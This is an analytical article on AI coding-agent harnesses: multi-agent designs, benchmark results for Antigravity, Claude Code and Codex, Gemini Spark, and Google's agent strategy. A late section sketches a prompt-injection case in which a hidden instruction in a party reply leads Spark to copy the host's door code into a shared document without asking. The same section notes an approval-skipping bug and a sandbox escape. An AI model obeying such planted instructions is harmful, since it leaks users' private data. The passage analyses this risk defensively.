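Teams also use more tokens because each teammate is a full session. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and about five or six tasks for each. It recommends a single session or ordinary subagents when most steps depend on earlier ones.

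One use Anthropic suggests is finding the cause of a puzzling bug. If two customers can sometimes both buy the shop's last umbrella, teammates could each investigate a different theory and try to disprove the others. Anthropic argues that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, and that a theory that survives the debate is much more likely to be right. This is reasonable, but Anthropic gives no measurements. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, letting agents message one another didn't raise their scores, though those agents were rebuilding programs, not looking for a bug.

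Antigravity's /swarm command is the closest equivalent. Both features are early versions, so a developer choosing between the tools today should give more weight to how well each tool's ordinary subagents work.

### Six designs, and where Antigravity fits

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agent programs as it stood in July. They divided the programs into six designs:

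1. One agent does everything, as in Aider and mini-SWE-agent.
2. The main agent starts one subagent at a time and waits for it, as in Mistral Vibe.
3. The main agent starts several subagents at once, each in its own session, as in OpenHands and OpenCode.
4. Agents form a tree, and each can inherit some of its parent's conversation, as in Codex. Codex can also start one subagent for every row of a spreadsheet file.
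5. Agents start further agents, which can reuse text that the model's servers have already processed for their parent, as in Claude Code.
6. Agents run as separate programs or behind a common protocol, as in Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes.

The study doesn't cover Antigravity or Cursor, whose code is closed. It covers Gemini CLI, the Antigravity CLI's predecessor, but that result doesn't apply to Antigravity because Gemini CLI ran its subagents one after another within a turn, whereas Antigravity runs them in parallel.

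Judging by Google's descriptions, Antigravity's ordinary subagents best fit the third design, and come closer to the fifth when they start their own subagents. The /swarm command resembles a feature of Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Hermes can run a planner, several parallel workers and a verifier that coordinate through a shared database. Google released /swarm four months after the study examined Hermes, but shared message boards are a much older idea in computing.

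For users, a subagent's starting context matters more than the number of categories. An Antigravity subagent starts without the main agent's conversation. Codex can give a subagent the whole conversation or only the last few turns. Either way, it leaves out tool calls and intermediate reasoning, which take up the most room. Claude Code can also start a copy of the main agent with the full conversation.

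Inheriting the conversation reduces the risk that the subagent misses something the main agent leaves out of its instructions. Details can still be lost when the subagent summarises its work. The inherited conversation also fills part of the subagent's context with text it may not need.

Barbaste and colleagues found some form of main agent with subagents in eight of the eleven programs. They consider this strong evidence that the teams arrived at the same solution independently. That conclusion seems too strong, because the study also documents a lot of copying. Codex uses almost exactly the same names as Claude Code for the points at which hooks run, and one of Hermes's prompts is explicitly modeled on OpenClaw. The design may well be good, but its popularity is weaker evidence of this if the teams borrowed it from one another.

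Copying has advantages for users. Cursor loads custom subagents from the folders that Claude Code and Grok use, so a team that switches to Cursor from either tool may not have to rewrite its subagents. Codex can import Claude Code's settings and past sessions.

### Why a score belongs to a model and its harness

A coding benchmark gives an agent a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The score depends on both the model and the harness, although people often treat it as a measure of the model alone. The model can only work with what the harness gives it, so the same model can get different scores in two tools. For example, if a harness drops an important error message when it shortens a long conversation, the model may repeat a failed fix.

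Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which software improved a simple harness. Changes to its tools, long-term memory and the code around the model raised the score, while changes to the system prompt alone did not. The improved harness also worked with models from other families.

A bigger harness isn't necessarily better. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, for running commands. This spring its developers reported that it fixed at least 74 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with reported scores of 72.7 percent for Claude Code and 69.1 percent for Codex. The tests used different models at different times, so they don't show that the small harness is the best of the three, but they suggest that much of the code in commercial tools serves purposes other than fixing bugs, such as security and a pleasant interface.

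Companies also update the model and harness together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, took about half as long with the new model and an updated Codex harness. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. Google likewise develops Gemini and Antigravity's harness together, so a Gemini model's score in another company's tool may understate what it can do in Antigravity.

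### What the benchmarks found

Kotlin (2026), the website of a programming language popular for Android apps, publishes one of the few tests that name both the tool and the model. It gave each combination 30 minutes per task. These are some of the results from 20 November:

| Tool and model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 1.4 million | 9.2 |
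| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | 1.8 million | 11.4 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 1.8 million | 6.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | 2.2 million | 6.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 5.0 million | 9.2 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | 2.6 million | 9.1 |
| Antigravity CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7% | $1.68 | 14.0 million | 21.3 |
| Antigravity CLI, Gemini 4 Argon | 55.0% | $2.23 | 7.0 million | 27.2 |

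Antigravity did poorly on every measure except cost, where it was in the middle. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it used ten times as many tokens per task as Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Including the cost of failed attempts, each solved task cost $1.12 with Claude Code and Opus 5.5, $2.68 with Antigravity and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and $4.43 with Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

The time limit probably hurt Antigravity. Its runs with Gemini 4 Argon averaged 27.2 minutes against a 30-minute limit, so more than half must have taken over 24 minutes. Some may have been close to a solution when time ran out, which would also help explain why Argon did worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight might see a smaller gap, but would pay for the extra time.

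The results also can't show whether Google's model or its harness was responsible, because the published list has no Gemini model in another tool and no Claude model in Antigravity. Antigravity's subscribers can choose Claude Opus 5.5, so testing that model in both Antigravity and another tool would separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Such a test would also be more useful to new customers, who can no longer choose either Gemini model in the table. The scores don't cover the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

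Cognition's FrontierCode applies a stricter standard by measuring whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that a change scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it, and is otherwise scored against a list of criteria. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning level and reports the average at the model's best level. On the 50 hardest tasks in the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7 percent.

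Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, so the difference between 13.4 and 49.1 percent doesn't measure how much the models improved.

FrontierCode mainly tests models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Cognition's own Devin. A Gemini score from one of these harnesses would be evidence about Gemini but wouldn't reflect Antigravity's tools or subagents.

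In September, the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails compared 17 models on their own tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 84 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 71 percent. Ruby on Rails (2026) ran each task only three times, so small differences may be due to chance. The 21-point gap between Claude and Gemini is less likely to be, but Gemini 3.7 Flash is a small, fast model, and Fable was then among Anthropic's strongest.

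These benchmarks don't help much in choosing a tool for running several agents, because they measure how well a tool or model completed each task, not whether subagents contributed. Li and colleagues did test the effect of subagents, and found that it differed between tools. A developer who plans to run large teams of agents should therefore try two tools on a typical piece of their own work, and count review time as well as completed tasks.

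### Did Google copy its rivals?

Gergely wrote that Antigravity 2.0 "resembles a clone of Codex's desktop app". He argued that Google had copied how the Codex and Claude apps let users start agents and keep track of them. He also noticed a folder called "Codex" in Google's launch video, and thought it would be embarrassing if Antigravity's developers were using a rival's product.

The new app does resemble the apps Gergely compared it with, and they came out first. But it grew out of Google's Agent Manager, which Google says had no rival when it was released. If that's true, Google can't have taken the idea of a screen for managing several agents from the Codex app, though it may have taken the later layout.

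The folder is weak evidence. It suggests that someone had used Codex on that computer, perhaps to try a competitor's product. Copying is also common among these companies, as the borrowed hook names in Codex show, so Google wouldn't be unusual in doing it. Antigravity also includes more than the apps Gergely compared, such as the option to run the same harness through the Gemini API.

CBINEWS instead compared the app to LM Studio, a program for chatting with language models on one's own computer, because both have a simple interface centred on conversation. Any app that replaces a code editor with a list of conversations will probably look like several others.

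Gergely's criticism of the launch holds up better than his charge of copying. He called the product rushed and poorly tested, and the faulty update that removed people's editor supports that criticism. He also doubted that Google would become a serious maker of developer tools, because it so often shuts down products that people rely on. He expected most users of Antigravity and Gemini CLI to try other companies' tools.

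### How many developers use each tool

Antigravity had 5 million weekly users by December, but this doesn't disprove Gergely's prediction of an exodus, because the figure doesn't show how many of the users from May stayed. It may also include people who use the app for research or writing, since Google now promotes it for both.

Cursor appears to be larger. When it introduced a cheaper plan for India this year, Cursor said that more than 3 million developers there used it, or about one in eleven of its users worldwide. That implies roughly 33 million users, but Cursor didn't say how recently someone must have used the product to count, so the figure could include many people who tried it once. If Google's figure of 5 million includes only people who were active that week, comparing the two would exaggerate Cursor's lead.

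Sales are better evidence that people find a tool useful. Cursor's revenue had reached about $4 billion by June, twice as much as three months earlier, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding tools. Cursor said it served 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies, but a company can count as a customer even if only one small team uses the product.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are an even rougher guide. Gemini CLI had about 105,000 stars in July, shortly after Google closed it to consumers. Closed-source tools such as Antigravity and Cursor have no comparable count.

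A reliable estimate of market share would need a survey that asked the same developers which of all the tools they use and which one they use most. Many would probably name more than one. In June, Databricks, a data software company, released Omnigent, a program that runs Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents through one interface, so a developer can have Codex review code that Claude Code wrote.

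## How does it serve Gemini Spark and Google's wider plans for agents?

Google also uses Antigravity's harness to run Gemini Spark, a personal agent for errands such as sorting email and keeping documents up to date. It has added the harness, or the Antigravity app itself, to several other products, and it develops its Gemini models to work with the harness. Sharing one harness across products suits a company that already owns Gmail, Search and a large cloud business, but Google has published little evidence that doing so makes its agents better than their rivals.

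### What Spark does for its users

Google built Spark for people who may never have written a program. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) lists tasks they can give it, such as checking each monthly credit card statement for new subscription fees, or collecting deadlines from a school's emails and sending both parents a daily summary. Spark can also turn meeting notes from emails and chats into a document and draft the email that goes with it.

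Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user closes a laptop or locks a phone. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reports that the agent uses dedicated virtual machines and that people can send it tasks at its own Gmail address.

Willison (2026), writing the day after the announcement, quotes Google's list of apps that Spark can connect to, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, YouTube and Maps. Google also promised connections to outside services, such as the restaurant booking site OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart. Spark gained other abilities over the summer:

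- On 1 July, Moon (2026), in *Gemini Spark comes to Google's Gemini app for macOS*, reported its arrival on Apple's computers, where Google had said it would work with local files.
- In mid-July, Google made it faster and let it read comments in Sheets and Slides, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you*.
- By August it had reached the Chrome browser. Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, notes that it can carry out a series of tasks with the user's own accounts and passwords.

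Users decide whether to turn Spark on and which apps it can access. Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails", but the announcement doesn't specify what else counts as high-stakes. Developers using Antigravity can write their own permission rules, whereas Google seems to set most of the rules in Spark.

Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the desktop app's Task mode does chores in the background and users can "approve every action with one tap". Google doesn't name Spark there, but the chores, such as summarising local files into a document, match its plans for Spark on the Mac. If every action needs a tap, the agent can't do much while its user is asleep.

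Spark began as a test for AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. In July Google opened it to Ultra subscribers in most other countries and to American AI Pro subscribers (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). It excluded the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced access for Australian Pro subscribers on 29 July. On 2 August Belfiore put the total at 160 countries. A shop owner in France could therefore use Antigravity but not Spark, unless Google has since extended access.

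### One errand, from invitation to shopping list

At I/O, Google vice president Josh Woodward showed Spark handling replies to a block party invitation, according to Gizmodo. Spark listed who was coming and what each guest would bring in a document that updated itself when new emails arrived. The table follows this task and adds a reminder to the guests that wasn't part of the demonstration.

| Step | Basis |
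|---|---|
| The host connects Gmail and Google Docs to Spark | Stated by Google |
| The host asks for a list of guests and what they are bringing | Shown at I/O |
| The work starts on a virtual machine in Google's cloud | Reported by The Next Web |
| Gemini outputs an instruction to search the inbox, and the harness runs the search and returns the emails | Inferred from how the harness works in Antigravity |
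| Spark writes the list into a document | Shown at I/O |
| A late reply arrives and Spark updates the document | Shown at I/O, without an explanation of how Spark detects the email |
| Spark drafts a reminder and asks the host before sending it | The approval is stated by Google, the reminder is invented |

Gmail could alert Spark to each new email, or Spark could check the inbox at intervals, which could be expensive. Hourly checks would mean 720 runs in a 30-day month. At $0.25 each, the low end of Google's estimate for typical managed-agent tasks, they would cost $180, nine times the price of AI Pro. A quick look at an inbox should cost much less, and Google doesn't have to pay its own list prices, but alerts would still avoid most of the runs.

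The approval rule only partly protects the host. Suppose the host shares the document with every guest, and someone sends a reply with a hidden instruction to copy the host's door code into the list. Spark would have to ask before emailing the code to anyone, but it already has permission to update the document, so it might add the code there without asking. Google may have other defences, and the host could reduce the risk by keeping the document private until the list is finished.

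Google has said very little about what the harness does in Spark. Its announcement only mentions that Spark "uses the Antigravity harness", and Google wrote in its FAQ that Spark runs on "Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity". Willison found this confusing because Google was using the name Antigravity for a desktop app, a command-line tool and a development kit, among other things.

In Spark, the harness probably runs the loop between the model and its tools and manages the context, as it does elsewhere. It may also start subagents, since Google planned to let Spark's users create their own. It is unclear whether the harness or separate code handles the approval requests and the connection to Gmail, and which model Spark has used since Google introduced Gemini 4.

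### Where else Antigravity has gone

Besides Spark, Google has linked Antigravity to AI Studio, which it describes as "powered by the Antigravity coding agent". People can describe an app in AI Studio and have the agent write it. If they export the project to Antigravity's desktop app, its context is exported too, so the agent on their computer has more than the code to start from.

Google's *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* announced that Antigravity was also coming to Search. In one example, Search builds an interactive picture of a gyroid, a curved surface that repeats in three dimensions. A coding agent is useful here because the picture doesn't need to exist on a web page already.

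In the autumn Google brought the Antigravity app to more places. *Google Antigravity Googlebook app hits the Play Store* (Li, 2026) reported on 30 September that a version for Googlebook, Google's new line of laptops, was available ahead of their launch. Two weeks later, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* (Li, 2026) called the integration a big update to the Gemini app. Google's download page describes it more modestly, as a way to open Antigravity "in one click".

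| Product | What it gets from Antigravity |
|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | The harness |
| Google AI Studio | The coding agent |
| Google Search | Antigravity's "power", which Google doesn't define |
| Gemini app for macOS | A button that opens Antigravity |
| Googlebook | A version of the app |
| Antigravity's Knowledge Work layout | The same app without the programming tools on display |

An announcement that mentions Antigravity doesn't always mean that the product runs on the harness. The button on the Mac may bring Antigravity new users, but it doesn't make the Gemini app more capable. The Knowledge Work layout is probably closest to Spark, since both can help non-programmers with research and writing.

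### Developing the model and the harness together

Google calls the harness "co-optimized" with its Gemini models. It hasn't published the method, but training of this kind usually works like this:

1. The model attempts many tasks in the harness, with the harness's real tools.
2. Software scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely.

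A model trained with Antigravity's editing tool should get better at specifying the right lines to replace. Google's engineers can also change the tool if the model keeps misusing it.

In *Google I/O 2026*, an analysis for the research firm Creative Strategies, Weinbach (2026) considers this the main strategic reason for Antigravity. Weinbach argues that Claude Code had already shown that a model is most useful when its maker trains it for the place where it will work, and that Google can learn from agents' failures in daily use and correct them in the next model. How much Google can learn from companies is uncertain, because those that connect Antigravity to Google Cloud get that service's data protections.

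The benefit is measurable, but it takes four scores. Let G₁ be Gemini's score in Antigravity and G₂ its score in another harness, and let C₁ and C₂ be Claude's scores in the same two harnesses. The gain from matching Gemini to Antigravity is

(G₁ − G₂) − (C₁ − C₂)

Suppose Gemini solves 60 percent of tasks in Antigravity and 50 percent in another harness, while Claude solves 70 and 68 percent. Claude's 2-point gain suggests that Antigravity is a slightly better harness in general, and the other 8 points of Gemini's 10-point gain come from the match between Gemini and Antigravity. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have published all four scores for the same tasks.

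Google's Mohan has given a reason to doubt that a harness is worth so much effort. In Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), a podcast from the month before I/O, he called anything built around a model, which includes a harness, "a massively depreciating asset", because the next model may be able to do the same job itself.

Mohan is probably right about some parts of the harness. In the experiments with Codex, subagents helped less as the models improved, so code that compensates for models stopping early may soon be unnecessary. Other parts should last longer. However capable Gemini becomes, it will need something to open the host's inbox, restrict its access and keep a record of what it did. If Mohan's argument holds, Google should expect to rewrite much of the harness with each generation of models, which would create some extra work for outside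 developers who depend on it. In September, for example, developers had 18 days to adapt to new tool names.

### The plan and the income

Before I/O, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, said Google was making Antigravity "a platform to develop and manage teams of autonomous AI agents", according to *Google Antigravity 2.0*, a repost of an article from The New Stack. On the technical side of this plan, Osmani and Blount (2026) write in *What Google I/O '26 means for developing agents on Google Cloud* that Google had consolidated its coding products for developers into a "single, powerful harness shared across multiple surfaces".

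Programming remains central to how Google presents the product. In *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), published on Google's blog on 30 November, Mohan explains how agents and the Gemini 4 models are changing programmers' everyday work.

Subscriptions are one source of income. AI Pro and AI Ultra include both Antigravity and, in the countries where Google offers it, Spark, so a family that subscribes to use Spark for errands also gets a larger coding quota. Google doesn't appear to publish revenue for either product. The Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users in May, and if one percent of them paid for AI Pro at the American price, Google would take in about $2.2 billion a year, a little over half the revenue figure reported for Cursor in June.

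The other source is cloud use, since companies that connect Antigravity to Google Cloud pay for the models there. Google can also earn money from developers who don't use Antigravity. Osmani and Blount point out that customers can keep a rival tool such as Claude Code and run the model behind it on Google's servers.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 900 million | May 2026 | People who use the Gemini app each month |
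| "Millions" | May 2026 | Developers building with Antigravity |
| 160 | August 2026 | Countries with access to Spark |
| 5 million | December 2026 | People who use Antigravity each week |

Antigravity's weekly users equal about 0.6 percent of the Gemini app's monthly users in May. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and dates, but it shows why Google would want a button for Antigravity in the Gemini app. There is no comparable figure for Spark. Its availability in 160 countries indicates how many people could subscribe, but not how many do or whether they trust it with their email.

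Google's *Gemini 3.5* also names six companies that were using or testing Gemini 3.5 Flash. Shopify, for example, ran subagents in parallel to forecast its merchants' growth, and Macquarie Bank was testing the model on documents of more than 100 pages. These examples show demand for the model, but Google doesn't mention whether the companies also used Antigravity's harness.

### Is Google catching up?

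Much of Google's plan for agents follows earlier products. Claude Code combined a model with a harness before Antigravity came out, and Willison described Spark as Google's competitor to OpenClaw.

Google's launch claims don't show that it had overtaken its competitors. Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 3.5 Flash "outperforms our latest frontier model, 3.1 Pro, on nearly all benchmarks" (The Next Web, 2026), but that compares two Google models. After about a week with Flash, Weinbach put it in roughly the same class as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found it much faster, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5.

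Weinbach doesn't consider this a serious weakness, reasoning that the strongest model determines the hardest task an agent can do, while a fast and cheap one determines how often people use it. This argument is convincing for the block party, which requires no difficult reasoning, but weaker for the web shop's code, where a fast agent that gets the discount wrong creates more work for the developer.

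Google's main advantage is that people already use its products. It can offer Spark to people who already keep their email, calendar and documents with Google, although other companies' agents can connect to Gmail too. Weinbach calls the combination hard to copy. That seems right for Search and Android, but less so for sharing an agent between products, since OpenAI also offers agents for both programming and office work.

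### Several products for the same errand

Google's agents overlap a good deal. Suppose that every Friday the owner of the web shop wants a list of customers who have asked about wrong bills. Spark could search the inbox and write the list. The Antigravity app could run the same request as an Automation, if the owner gave it access to the emails. A programmer could schedule a managed agent to do it. Daily Brief, another Google agent announced in May, already picks out urgent emails each morning.

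Companies have still more choices. Osmani and Blount arrange Google Cloud's tools on a ladder with four rungs:

| Rung | For whom |
|---|---|
| Agent Studio | Business teams that don't write code |
| Managed Agents API | Technical teams that want Google to run the agent |
| Antigravity | Developers who direct agents as they work on code |
| Agent Development Kit | Engineers who want to design the whole system, with any model |

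They argue that customers can start with a simple tool and move to a more flexible one later. For instance, an agent made in Agent Studio should be able to work for one made with the Agent Development Kit, because both use a protocol called A2A. When they wrote this in May, Google hadn't yet finished connecting managed agents to A2A.

The ladder helps a company with engineers, but it doesn't help the shop owner choose between Spark and an Automation. Weinbach lists this kind of product sprawl among the risks of Google's strategy, along with customers becoming dependent on Google. The risk of dependence is greater if the model works best in Google's harness. Osmani and Blount reply that Google's cloud works with other companies' coding agents, and that Google intends skills written for Antigravity to work across its surfaces. But moving a skill between Google products doesn't help a customer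 who wants to leave Google.

### When the shared harness has a fault

A flaw in a shared harness also affects every product that uses it. Suppose five products each have their own harness, and each harness has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. At least one product will have a flaw in 41 percent of years, but all five will almost never have one in the same year. If the products share one harness with the same risk, a serious flaw will occur in only 10 percent of years, but it will affect all five at once.

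The average number of affected products is the same in both cases. Google gains because its engineers have one program to examine and repair instead of five. But a single flaw that worked against both a developer's code and a family's email would expose more people, and more of each person's life, to an attacker.

Antigravity has already inherited flaws from Windsurf this way. The command-line tool had a bug that made it drop some of its "ask first" rules. If Spark relied on the same code for its approval requests, a similar bug could let it send the reminder to the party guests without asking the host.

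Not every fault would spread. The escape from the sandbox on macOS depended on Apple's operating system, so it shouldn't affect an agent in Google's cloud. Google can also repair Spark on its own servers, while users of the desktop app remain exposed until they install an update. Google (2026) lists protections among Antigravity's features, such as hiding passwords from agents, and improvements to these could also reach several products at once.

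No public report appears to describe a harness fault that affected Spark and Antigravity at the same time. Google could reduce the risk from such a fault by releasing each new version of the harness in one product first, and by checking approvals in separate code that the harness can't override. It hasn't said whether it does either.
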